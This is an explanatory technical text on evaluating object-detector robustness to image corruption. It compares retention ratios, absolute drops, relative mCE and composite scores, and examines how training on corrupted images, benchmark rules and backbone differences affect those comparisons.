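In the four Faster R-CNN rows, the drop stays close to 18 points while the ratio climbs from 50.2% to 56.6%, so stronger backbones improved robustness as measured by the ratio but barely changed it as measured by the drop. In the rows with ResNet-50 and different heads, the ratio stays close to 50% while the drop grows from about 18 points to 20.5. Better heads therefore made no difference to the ratio and slightly reduced robustness as measured by the drop. Both kinds of improvement raised the corrupted score.

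The climbing ratio follows from the steady drop. Since

$$\mathrm{rPC} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{drop}}{P}$$

a detector that always loses 18.1 points keeps 50% of a clean score of 36.3 and 56% of a clean score of 41.3. That is nearly the whole of the rise in the table. Michaelis and colleagues describe the pattern as a fixed penalty, which they found for every kind of corruption except blur.

They concluded that robustness improves mainly through a better backbone, because the head cannot recover what the backbone has lost. The best evidence is a comparison of two detectors with almost the same clean score. Faster R-CNN with the larger ResNeXt-101 scores 41.3 on clean images and 23.4 on corrupted ones, while Cascade Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 scores 41.2 and 20.7. Because the clean scores are so close, the detector with the stronger backbone is better on the corrupted score, the drop and the ratio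 alike. Its ratio is 56.6%, against 50.2% for the other detector.

A second pair of detectors gives the same result. With some of ResNet-50's ordinary filters replaced by deformable ones, which adapt their shape to the image, Faster R-CNN scores 40.0 on clean images and 22.4 on corrupted ones. Cascade R-CNN scores slightly higher on clean images, at 40.4, but only 20.1 on corrupted ones.

The drop from clean to corrupted score is a poor way to compare detectors whose clean scores are far apart. RetinaNet has the lowest corrupted score in the table (17.8) and Hybrid Task Cascade has the highest (32.7), but their drops are nearly the same, at 17.8 and 17.9.

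### What "relative" means

Researchers use the word "relative" for at least three different calculations. One is the retention ratio, which Pathak and colleagues call relative robustness. *MSC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for the cameras and laser scanners of self-driving cars, calls it the "resilience score", and *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) calls it the "robustness score".

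The word "absolute" can also be misleading. *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (2022) defines absolute robustness as 1 − (drop / 100). A detector that never finds anything has no drop, so it would get a perfect 1.

Another relative measure comes from the paper that introduced ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, scored classifiers by their error rate $E$, the percentage of images they label wrongly. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the authors divided each classifier's error on a corruption by the error of AlexNet, an early neural network, on the same corruption. The average of these over the fifteen corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For the relative version they first subtract each network's clean error:

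$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is a network's rise in error divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the corruptions and multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 is slightly less robust than AlexNet by relative corruption error but nearly twice as robust by retention ratio. AlexNet's error rises 45.1 points, from 43.5% on clean images to an average of 88.6% under the noise. ResNet-50's error rises about 47 points, from 23.9% to about 71%, which gives it a relative corruption error of 104, compared with 100 for AlexNet. The retention ratio is the share of a network's clean accuracy that remains under the noise. AlexNet keeps 11.4 of its 56.5 points, or 20%, and ResNet-50 keeps about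 29 of its 76.1 points, or 38%.

This affects the well-known finding by Hendrycks and Dietterich that classifiers became more accurate on corrupted images between AlexNet and ResNet mainly because they became more accurate in general, while robustness in itself barely changed. Over all fifteen corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. The finding holds if robustness means losing few points, but it is much less clear if robustness means keeping a large share of clean accuracy. Not every newer network does badly on relative mCE, though. ResNeXt-50 has a relative mCE of 88.6, with a clean error only one point lower than ResNet-50's.

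The remaining meaning concerns training methods. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared a model $f'$ that had special robustness training with the model $f$ it derives from. Their relative robustness is the difference between the two models' accuracies on the shifted images, meaning images that differ in some systematic way from the standard test set:

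$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

This measure does not use the clean scores. For the COCO detectors, with the standard one as the parent, it gives +2.2 points for combined training and −4.1 for stylised-only training. Pathak and colleagues' relative robustness for the same stylised-only detector is 0.66, the best of the three. Without a formula, a reader who sees "relative robustness" could think this detector is either the best or the worst.

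| Measure | Calculation | Value if nothing changes | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention ratio (rPC) | corrupted score ÷ own clean score | 100% | higher |
| Relative mCE | own rise in error ÷ AlexNet's rise, averaged | 0 | lower |
| Relative robustness (Taori and colleagues) | shifted score − clean parent's shifted score | 0 | higher |

Taori and colleagues meant relative robustness as a check on effective robustness, which compares a model with the trend across many ordinary models. On a set of video frames, classifiers with adversarial training (training on images altered specifically to cause mistakes) beat the trend by 6.7 points on average. Yet the relative robustness of adversarially trained ResNet-50 models averaged −8.5 points, so the training had made them worse on those frames.

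### The case for ratios

A model's score on corrupted images depends on both its general accuracy and its resistance to corruption. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on shifted images and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model still scores one point higher on the shifted images, but its retention ratio of 84%, against 94% for the first, shows that it is less robust. An engineer looking for methods that resist corruption would want to study the first model, even if the second is more useful today.

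Michaelis and colleagues follow this reasoning in their benchmark rules. They rank detectors by the corrupted score but also require each submission to include the clean score and the ratio, so readers can tell whether a gain came from better detection in general or from better resistance to corruption.

Pathak and colleagues add that the ratio allows comparison between models and between datasets, because it does not depend on absolute performance. This argument has some merit for datasets. A loss of 18 points is half the score of a detector that started at 36, but less than a quarter of the score of one that started at 80. The ratio also has no units, so it seems to avoid the problem that Pascal-C uses AP50 and COCO-C uses AP.

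It only partly does so, because the two scores respond differently to the same damage. In the three-dog example used to explain average precision, if noise reduced the overlap of the detector's best box from 97% to 72% and changed nothing else, AP50 would stay at 55.6, a ratio of 100%. AP averaged over the ten thresholds would fall from 42.2 to 25.6, a ratio of 61%. Some of the gap between the 60.4% on Pascal-C and the 50.2% on COCO-C may therefore come from the choice of score. The 50.2% on COCO-C and the 33.4% on Cityscapes-C are more comparable because both use AP.

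The claim is harder to accept for models. Pathak and colleagues themselves found that the ratio rises roughly linearly with accuracy across their open-vocabulary detectors. More accurate detectors may be more robust, but a fixed drop in accuracy would also make the ratio rise, as it did with the Faster R-CNN backbones. The ratio therefore does not fully remove the effect of general accuracy.

### What a ratio leaves out

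Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020) point out in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* that an untrained classifier guessing at random would get a perfect ratio, since corruption cannot make its guesses worse. They recommend using the ratio only to compare models with similar clean accuracy. The two Michaelis pairs above meet that condition, but the standard and stylised-only COCO detectors do not, since their clean scores are 36.3 and 21.5.

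A recent benchmark outside computer vision has an especially clear case. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, tested models that estimate a quantity from several sensors while one sensor fails. They borrowed mPC and rPC from object detection but applied them to errors, so for both numbers lower is better and an rPC of 1 means no loss. Two of their models estimate heart rate from a wristband, with errors in beats per minute:

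| Model | Error, all sensors working | Average error, one sensor failing | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 2.41 | 5.27 | 2.19 |
| PatchTSMixer | 9.32 | 10.25 | 1.10 |

PatchTSMixer is much more robust than ModernTCN when measured by ratio. ModernTCN's error more than doubles when a sensor fails, but is still well below PatchTSMixer's error with every sensor working, so ModernTCN is the better choice for measuring heart rate.

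Brandt and colleagues also found the stylised-training pattern in one of their training methods. They retrained a transformer with randomly chosen sensors switched off. Averaged over nine datasets, its rPC improved from 1.72 to 1.48, but its average error with a failing sensor rose from 1.48 to 1.62 times that of the best model on each dataset. The ratio improved because the method raised the error with working sensors even more. They recommend reading the ratio together with the absolute error and a third number, the severity of failure at which the model does no better than always guessing the average.

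The absolute scores can also be closer than in these examples. *COD10K-C* (2026) tests networks that look for camouflaged animals and scores them by Dice, an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. Under JPEG compression, SINet-v2 falls from 0.734 to 0.636 and RobustCODLite from 0.685 to 0.626. RobustCODLite keeps 91% of its clean score and SINet-v2 87%, but SINet-v2 still scores slightly higher. In rain, RobustCODLite has both the better ratio and the higher score, 0.664 against 0.632.

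### A composite score

Some researchers have tried to put clean accuracy and robustness into one number. Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, tested AI models that answer questions about charts, after damaging the charts at three levels of difficulty. They objected that earlier robustness scores treat equal losses as equivalent even when the models differ in clean accuracy, and proposed this score for each level instead:

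$$R_x = 1 - \frac{1 - A_x}{r_x^2 + 1/A_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad r_x = A_x / A_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly with undamaged charts, $A_x$ is the share at damage level $x$, and $r_x$ is the retention ratio at that level. The composite score $R$ is the average of $R_x$ over the three levels. The numerator $1 - A_x$ is the share of wrong answers. The denominator contains $r_x^2$, so a model that keeps more of its accuracy gets a smaller deduction.

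The other part of the denominator, $1/A_{\text{clean}}$, is large when clean accuracy is low, which also shrinks the deduction. Moured and colleagues write that a model scores 0 if it fails completely at every level and 1 if it doesn't degrade, but their formula gives neither result. With $A_x = 0$ throughout, $R$ equals $1 - A_{\text{clean}}$, so a model that fails completely on damaged charts gets 0.20 if its clean accuracy was 80% and 0.80 if its clean accuracy was 20%. A model that stays at 50% throughout gets 0.83. The formula does reproduce the published results (81.84 for the model Qwen2.5-VL on visual damage, for example), so the mistake seems to be in the description.

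With the average COCO scores divided by 100, the formula gives 0.73 for standard training, 0.75 for combined training and 0.83 for stylised-only training. Stylised-only training again comes first, although its detector has the worst clean and corrupted scores. A detector with the same clean score of 21.5 that found nothing in corrupted images would get 0.785, which is still higher than combined training.

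Chart models are usually more accurate than that, which makes the problem milder, but it appears in the published results too. These are the accuracies of two models under visual damage:

| Model | Clean | Easy | Middle | Hard | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyChart | 83.60 | 77.88 | 57.45 | 28.47 | 69.76 |
| UReader | 59.30 | 52.88 | 42.19 | 26.30 | 71.84 |

TinyChart answers more questions correctly at every level and has the lower composite score.

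*RoHOI* (2025), a benchmark for recognising what people are doing with the objects around them, uses a different composite score, which adjusts for the clean score and penalises variation across corruption levels. This could help to reveal a sudden collapse that an average may hide. However, a detector that scores low throughout can easily be steady. In the Foggy Cityscapes test, the stylised-only detector varied least, from 26.2 in light fog to 22.5 in dense fog, but it had the lowest score of the three in light and medium fog.

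Every formula of this kind fixes how much accuracy on clean images counts relative to accuracy on corrupted ones. The right weighting depends on how often the detector will encounter bad images and how harmful it is to miss an object in them, and the designer of a benchmark can't know either. Reporting both the clean and corrupted scores lets readers choose the weighting themselves and calculate the drop and the ratio. They couldn't recover a detector's clean score of 21.5 from a ratio of 65.6% alone.

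## What training on corrupted images does to the comparison

Readers also need to know what images a detector was trained on to interpret its score on corrupted images. Suppose two detectors both score 40 on foggy test images. One was trained only on clear photographs, and the other on thousands of images from the same fog generator as the test. The first detector's score measures generalisation, or how well its learning from clear images carries over to fog. The second's is closer to an ordinary test score, because it was trained on the same kind of fog, though not on the same photographs.

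A test corruption counts as "seen" if the detector's training images included it and "unseen" otherwise. The same corruption, such as fog, can be seen for one detector and unseen for another, so a results table that lists both detectors mixes performance on seen and unseen corruptions. Training on a corruption reduces the part of the performance drop that comes from unfamiliarity, but perhaps only for that corruption and similar ones.

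The average corrupted score does not show whether a gain extends to corruptions the detector was not trained on. Three of COCO-C's fifteen corruptions are noise. If training on noise raised those three scores by 10 points each and left the other twelve unchanged, the average would rise by 2.0 points. Adding stylised images to the training set raised that average by 2.2 points on COCO without using any of the fifteen corruptions. The gains are similar, but only stylised training would have improved results on corruptions the developers had not prepared for.

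### The benchmark rules

The designers of both main benchmarks wanted to measure generalisation and wrote rules to protect that measurement. Hendrycks and Dietterich at first ruled out training on any of ImageNet-C's 75 combinations of corruption and severity, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018). In the final paper of 2019, they call such training "discouraged" and ask researchers to state clearly whether they did it. They allow standard augmentation and other distortions, such as uniform noise. They made the rule because fitting the test corruptions would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness.

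For COCO-C and its two sister benchmarks, Michaelis and colleagues kept the strict rule that detectors may not be trained on any of the fifteen test corruptions. Developers may use four others for validation, which means choosing settings before the final test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Without these, a developer might try ten versions of a training method and keep the one with the best COCO-C score. That would fit the method to the benchmark even if the training images contained none of the test corruptions.

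However, the four validation corruptions are fairly similar to those in the test set. Speckle noise resembles the test set's three noise corruptions, and Gaussian blur resembles its defocus blur. A developer who trains or tunes on them follows the rules and still gets some of the advantage the rules were meant to prevent.

### The case for training on the expected condition

The owner of a camera on a foggy coast expects fog, so the obvious choice is to train the detector on foggy images. In the drone-fog study, this brought scores in synthetic fog close to the clean score. A test that forbids such training excludes the best system available to this owner or makes its developer enter a weaker one, so the ranking understates what the developer could deliver.

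Michaelis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every condition a detector will encounter. Their example is a fleet of self-driving cars whose training data covered common weather but included hardly any snowflakes as large as those falling one November afternoon. The coastal camera will also encounter conditions its owner did not plan for, such as salt on the lens or a failing sensor.

Both arguments are sound, but they call for different tests. The rule suits a researcher who wants to know whether a training method produces general robustness. The camera's owner should ignore it for fog and train on fog, but should still test on some unseen corruptions in case the camera meets conditions the owner didn't expect. Neither learns much from a single average that mixes seen and unseen corruptions.

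### How far training on one distortion carries

The distinction would hardly matter if training on one corruption helped with all the others. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested whether it does for image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. Each network in the first group was trained on one kind of distortion, at strengths drawn from the levels used in the test, and these networks consistently outperformed human observers on the distortion they were trained on.

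Networks trained on one distortion did very badly on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was no better than guessing on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. With 16 classes, guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. The two kinds of noisy image look much the same to a person.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on uniform noise plus one other distortion, and on all distortions but one. Michaelis and colleagues cite the study as evidence that even training on a variety of distortions does not make a network robust to a new one.

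Other early experiments gave similar results. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe a 2016 study by Vasiljevic and colleagues, in which fine-tuning a classifier on one type of blur was not enough for it to handle other types, and fine-tuning on several could slightly lower performance. In their own 2018 paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich tried stability training, which teaches a network to give a noisy image nearly the same class probabilities as the clean original. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 with every combination of three uniform noise strengths and three weightings of the method. All nine versions had a worse mean corruption error than the ordinary network, and the method did not help even on the benchmark's own noise corruptions.

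These were classifiers trained on a narrow set of distortions. Later methods use broader mixtures of image changes and transfer better, though less well than you would expect from their benchmark scores.

### Corruptions unlike the benchmark's

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether a corruption is really unseen just because the training recipe doesn't name it. In a small experiment, they trained classifiers on images made by overlaying shifted, rotated or otherwise moved copies of a photograph. The classifiers improved on motion blur without having trained on it. Overlaid copies of a shifted photograph look rather like motion blur. Training with colour changes did not improve results on motion blur.

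To measure resemblance, they passed images through an ordinary classifier and recorded how far each change moved the features in its last hidden layer, averaged over many images. If $f(t)$ is that average movement for an image change $t$, the distance between a training augmentation and a test corruption is

$$d = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[f(c)\right] \right\rVert$$

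Here $\mathbb{A}$ is a large sample of the changes the augmentation can produce, and the second term averages over random instances of the corruption. The formula uses the closest sample instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

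They then compared 512 combinations of simple image changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, error tended to be lower when the distance was smaller (rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness was one of the exceptions.

For the main test they built 30 new corruptions and picked the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, and noise of a single frequency. They also chose the set so that an ordinary classifier would find it about as hard as ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates in per cent for ResNet-50, with the reduction relative to ordinary training:

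| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new set | Reduction, ImageNet-C | Reduction, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
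| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

All seven methods lose part of their advantage on the new set. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, loses the most and keeps only an eighth of its reduction. AugMix, which blends several differently edited copies of each image, keeps about 60%. On ImageNet-C the two are almost tied, so the benchmark alone gives no hint of the difference. (ANT and the DeepAugment rows use models that other teams trained with different settings, so their reductions are less exact.)

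Five other models, whose robustness comes mainly from larger training sets or better architectures, did not do consistently worse on the new corruptions. Their errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points from ImageNet-C to the new set, which suggests that the new corruptions are not harder for robust models in general.

The result depends on which ten corruptions are in the set. Without the checkerboard and one kind of noise, ordinary training has an error of 57.4%. AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian hardly improve on that, with errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, but AugMix lowers it to 54.3%. A camera is also unlikely to produce a checkerboard, so a poor score on it matters little for most uses. Still, the experiment shows that gains on ImageNet-C come partly from the training augmentation resembling the test.

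### What has changed since

The pattern is still visible in 2026. Yang and colleagues' filter-selection method raised the COCO-C score of all seven detectors they tested, though by only 0.5 to 0.7 points for the five with a ResNet-50 backbone. They also tested classifiers on ImageNet-C and on Mintun's set of dissimilar corruptions. For ResNet-50, the method lowered mean corruption error by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C (76.7 to 72.4) and by 1.2 on Mintun's set (79.4 to 78.2). When they added the method to AugMix, the error fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but rose by 0.6 on Mintun's set.

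Not every model follows the pattern. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network trained with a modern recipe, improved by about 3 points on both sets.

Their method also shows that clean and corrupted training can be hard to separate. It uses corrupted images to select the filters, so those images influence the finished network even though the ordinary training steps do not use them. An evaluator should therefore count them as exposure to corruption.

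Pre-training has brought a larger change. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, note that web image collections already contain blur, compression artefacts and other common defects. Models trained on such collections have therefore already been exposed to most ImageNet-C corruptions, and a high score may reflect that exposure instead of generalisation. Li and colleagues designed six stranger distortions to replace these corruptions. On the new distortions, the best models now match or beat the best human observers, whereas in 2018 Geirhos and colleagues had found people more robust on nearly every distortion.

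Many open-vocabulary detectors start from a backbone trained on web images. They count as clean-trained here if their developers never deliberately added corruptions, but their training images may still have included blur or JPEG compression. It is safer to treat these corruptions as unseen for the older Faster R-CNN with an ImageNet backbone.

### Direct training, restoration and joint training

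*FR-DETR* (Nguyen and Le, 2026) compares three ways of preparing a detector for bad weather. The first trains the detector directly on degraded images. The second puts a frozen restoration network in front of the detector. The third trains an image enhancer and the detector together, so that the enhancer learns what helps detection.

They used RT-DETR with a small ResNet-18 backbone and five object classes. For training, they took 8,111 Pascal VOC photographs and made foggy copies with the standard haze formula. One test set contains 2,734 photographs with fog from the same formula, so the fog-trained detectors have seen this type of fog in training. The other is RTTS, the collection of real hazy photographs described earlier. AP75 is average precision at the 75% overlap threshold.

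| Approach | Synthetic fog, AP50 | Synthetic fog, AP75 | Real fog, AP50 | Real fog, AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RT-DETR, no restoration | 77.36 | 62.14 | 46.23 | 28.51 |
| Frozen ConvIR | 79.20 | 63.78 | 46.37 | 28.21 |
| Frozen PHATNet | 76.98 | 62.40 | 42.49 | 26.31 |
| Frozen Histoformer | 79.64 | 63.85 | 46.15 | 28.71 |
| Frozen DCPT | 80.93 | 65.23 | 44.22 | 26.84 |
| Frozen MoceIR | 79.84 | 64.45 | 43.36 | 26.60 |
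| Direct training, RT-DETR | 80.93 | 63.97 | 46.97 | 26.96 |
| Joint training, MGDIP | 82.14 | 66.14 | 46.30 | 27.81 |
| Joint training, DENet | 81.22 | 64.24 | 46.97 | 27.13 |
| Joint training, CPA | 81.94 | 65.55 | 47.24 | 27.55 |
| Direct training, FR-DETR | 82.41 | 66.36 | 48.41 | 29.41 |

The plain detector in the first row appears to be clean-trained. Direct training gains 3.57 points of AP50 over this baseline on synthetic fog but only 0.74 on real fog. At the stricter threshold, it gains 1.83 points on synthetic fog and loses 1.55 on real fog, so its boxes fit the objects less closely there. Someone who looked only at the synthetic test would conclude that fog training clearly works. The real photographs also differ from Pascal VOC in their streets and cameras, which fog training cannot correct, but a street camera would have to handle such images.

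Frozen restoration has the same weakness. On synthetic fog, DCPT matches direct training on AP50 and beats it on AP75, but on real fog it scores 2 points lower than no restoration. Joint training improves on direct training by up to 1.2 points of AP50 on synthetic fog, but by almost nothing on real fog. It also slows detection, from 54 images a second for RT-DETR alone to 13 with CPA and 8 with MGDIP.

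Nguyen and Le's own design, FR-DETR, sharpens the detector's features instead of the image. It also trains on foggy images, so the fair comparison is with the RT-DETR trained directly on foggy images. FR-DETR's AP50 is 1.48 points higher than that model's on synthetic fog and 1.44 points higher on real fog. Its gain over the clean-trained RT-DETR is 5.05 points on synthetic fog, but most of that comes from training on foggy images.

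The main score in their fog results, labelled AP, must be calculated differently from COCO's average over ten overlap thresholds. For direct training on synthetic fog, the score is 76.09, with 80.93 at 50% overlap and 63.97 at 75%. Because AP falls as the threshold rises, COCO's average could not exceed about 72.5. The AP column shows the same contrast, with direct training 2.85 points ahead of the plain detector on synthetic fog and 0.14 ahead on real fog.

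A second benchmark in the study mixes heavy fog, rain and snow, most of it synthetic. The directly trained detector scores 8.22 AP, the best frozen restorer 4.52 and the plain detector 3.78. The training and test images come largely from the same source collections, and the fog has the same three main densities in both, so the test again mostly covers conditions seen in training. If the plain detector was trained on the 6,532 clean originals that Nguyen and Le set aside for baselines, it also had fewer than half as many training images as the others, which had 15,000.

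### The 92.3% retention in COD10K-C

The main result of *COD10K-C*, the camouflaged-animal benchmark, is that a small new network, RobustCODLite, keeps 92.3% of its clean-image score on corrupted images, compared with 87.7% for SINet-v2, 84.8% for ZoomNet and 84.1% for PFNet.

The benchmark has eight corruption types at five severities. RobustCODLite's training applied one of eight corruption types to each image, at a severity from 1 to 4. The training description doesn't name the types, but they are almost certainly the benchmark's eight, since the paper mentions no other set of eight. If so, 32 of the 40 test conditions also occurred in training, and the other eight are the same corruptions at severity 5. The three rival networks ran with their public weights and had no such training.

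The 92.3% therefore measures how well RobustCODLite performs on conditions it trained for, while the rivals' figures measure how well they generalise to conditions they did not train for. Even so, SINet-v2 averages higher on corrupted images, with a Dice score of 0.644 against RobustCODLite's 0.632.

One experiment in the paper isolates the effect of the corrupted training images by training the same network without them. The network's Dice score on corrupted images falls from 0.632 to 0.591, while its clean score barely changes, from 0.685 to 0.683. It therefore keeps 86.5% of its clean score on corrupted images, slightly less than SINet-v2 does. Training on corrupted images thus adds about 0.04 Dice on corrupted images without visibly lowering the clean score, although this result comes from a single training run. How much SINet-v2 would gain from the same training is unknown.

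Motion blur at severity 5, the strongest level, is a small test of transfer because RobustCODLite did not train on it. RobustCODLite leads SINet-v2 there by 0.123 (0.562 against 0.439), compared with 0.107 at severity 4, which it did train on. Its training evidently carried over to a somewhat stronger blur of the same type. This agrees with Mintun and colleagues' finding that networks generalise among similar image changes, but it does not show how the network would do on glare or a cracked lens.

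### From synthetic corruptions to real weather

Stylised training is a cleaner test of generalisation, and Michaelis and colleagues' scores on Foggy Cityscapes and BDD100K show how far its gains extend. The table gives the AP points that the standard detector lost relative to clear or daytime images, and how many of those points combined training recovered.

| Condition | Loss, standard training | Gain from combined training | Share of loss regained |
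|---|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 6.2 | 2.0 | 32% |
| Medium synthetic fog | 11.3 | 4.8 | 42% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 17.7 | 7.5 | 42% |
| Real rain | 0.2 | 0.4 | loss too small |
| Real snow | 4.2 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Real night | 8.5 | 1.0 | 12% |

Combined training helps in all six conditions, and Michaelis and colleagues conclude that robustness to synthetic corruptions is connected with robustness to natural ones. The connection looks much weaker on real photographs, partly because rain barely reduced the standard detector's performance, leaving little to regain. That does not explain the night result, where the loss was large.

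Yang and colleagues' results for segmentation networks show a similar gap. They tested the same six designs on Cityscapes-C and on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night. These are the changes in mean IoU that their method produced:

| Network | Change on Cityscapes-C | Change on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| PSPNet | +3.5 | +1.6 |
| Mask2Former | +6.3 | −0.2 |
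| CCNet | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| DANet | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| GCNet | +3.5 | +3.8 |

The average gain is about 4 points on synthetic corruptions and 0.9 in real conditions, and most of the gain in real conditions comes from GCNet. Mask2Former has the largest synthetic gain but does slightly worse on the real photographs. For detection, the method improved Faster R-CNN by 1.6 points in rain at night and 0.4 in rain at dusk. Gains on synthetic corruptions are therefore a reason to try a method in real weather, but they predict poorly how much it will help.

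### A procedure for the evaluator

An evaluator who wants to compare corruption-trained detectors with a clean-trained one can proceed as follows.

1. List every degradation in every training stage, including pre-training. Michaelis and colleagues found that pre-training the backbone on stylised and ordinary ImageNet pictures raised a Pascal VOC detector's corrupted score from 45.7 to 50.6, although the detector itself then trained on clean photographs. Rare degradations belong on the list too, because a small share of the training images can be enough. The list should name the software and its settings as well as the corruption. Becker and colleagues, in their taxonomy study, show that two toolkits both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 with quite different strengths. For a backbone trained on web images, the honest entry for common defects is "unknown".

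2. Split the results into seen and unseen corruptions and average each group separately. When two detectors had different training, the comparison of generalisation should use only corruptions that neither of them saw. Close relatives of a training corruption are weak evidence: if a detector trained on Gaussian noise, a good score on shot noise says little about fog.

3. Hold out whole families. A developer could train on noise, blur and digital corruptions, test on weather, and then repeat the exercise with each of the other groups held out, which takes four training runs. The benchmark's four groups are only a rough guide to resemblance. Glass blur, for instance, moves pixels about at random, and Mintun and colleagues found that it behaved more like noise for the augmentations they studied. Becker and colleagues offer a finer division into twelve groups, according to where in the imaging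 process a degradation arises and what it looks like. Holding out everything that looks like blur is stricter than holding out only the blur that comes from the lens. Developers also need separate families for tuning and for the final test, as Mintun and colleagues recommend.

4. Add real degraded images, preferably from the site where the detector will work, with clear images from the same cameras for comparison. Someone should look through them first. A label such as "rainy" may mean a downpour or only a wet road.

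## Matching two detectors that share a backbone

Training on corrupted images often changes a detector's score by only a point or two, so any other difference between two detectors can hide or mimic the effect. An evaluator therefore wants a matched pair, two detectors that differ only in whether their training included corrupted images. The usual first step is to give both the same backbone.

Michaelis and colleagues apply this rule on the leaderboard of the Robust Detection Benchmark, which comprises COCO-C and two related datasets. Every detector in the main tables has a ResNet-50 backbone, and results with other backbones go in a separate table. They urge entrants to keep to ResNet-50 because otherwise "robustness gains cannot be disentangled from improved overall performance". The leaderboard ranks detectors by their score on corrupted images, which a stronger backbone raises even without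 robustness training. In the backbone comparison described earlier, moving Faster R-CNN from ResNet-50 to the larger ResNeXt-101 raised its score on corrupted COCO images by 5.2 points, while adding stylised training images raised it by 2.2.

The rule suits someone comparing training methods. It is less useful to someone choosing a detector, for whom a better backbone is a good way to get a higher score. Even for comparing training methods, the rule is only a start, because "ResNet-50" specifies how the layers are arranged but not how a developer trained them or what the rest of the detector contains.

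### Two detectors with one name

PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn* provides two pretrained detectors that can both be described as "Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 FPN backbone".

| | Original version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean AP on COCO | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Weights | 41.8 million | 43.7 million |
| Operations per image | 134 billion | 280 billion |
| Box head | two fully connected layers | four convolutional layers, one fully connected |
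| Normalisation in the backbone | frozen | ordinary |
| Training recipe | close to the original paper's | "enhanced" |

The 9.7-point gap is almost twice the 5.0 points that Faster R-CNN gained on clean images from the larger ResNeXt-101. If a developer trains the original version on foggy images and compares it with a downloaded copy of version 2, the backbones will match by name, but the fog training will probably look harmful even if it worked.

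Input resolution can matter as much. The same library has two Faster R-CNN models with a small MobileNet backbone and the same number of weights. The one that resizes each image so that its shorter side is 800 pixels scores 32.8, while the one that uses 320 pixels scores 22.8. The 320-pixel model also considers fewer candidate regions, which may explain some of the gap. Resolution also affects the corruption, because shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels and so removes some of the noise. A detector with a small input size may therefore get an easier noise test than its partner.

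### Normalisation and frozen layers

ResNet-50 contains many batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a convenient range. For each channel of the features, such a layer computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During ordinary training, the layer computes the mean and variance from the current batch of images and keeps running averages of both for later use. PyTorch's original Faster R-CNN freezes these values when it starts from pre-trained weights, while version 2 lets them change.

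The running averages depend on the training images. Suppose a channel averages 1.0 on clear images and 0.4 on foggy ones. A detector trained on an equal mixture would store about 0.7, which matches neither condition. A detector with frozen normalisation would keep the value from its pre-training, regardless of the images it was later trained on. If only one detector in a pair has frozen normalisation, part of the difference between them comes from this setting.

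Developers may also freeze whole layers. By default, PyTorch's pre-trained Faster R-CNN trains only the last three of the backbone's five blocks, so the earliest layers keep their weights from ImageNet pre-training. According to Pathak and colleagues, noise affects these early layers most. They compared the features of clean and pixelated images at several depths and found the largest differences near the input. A detector can't adapt its frozen layers to noise, however many noisy images it trains on.

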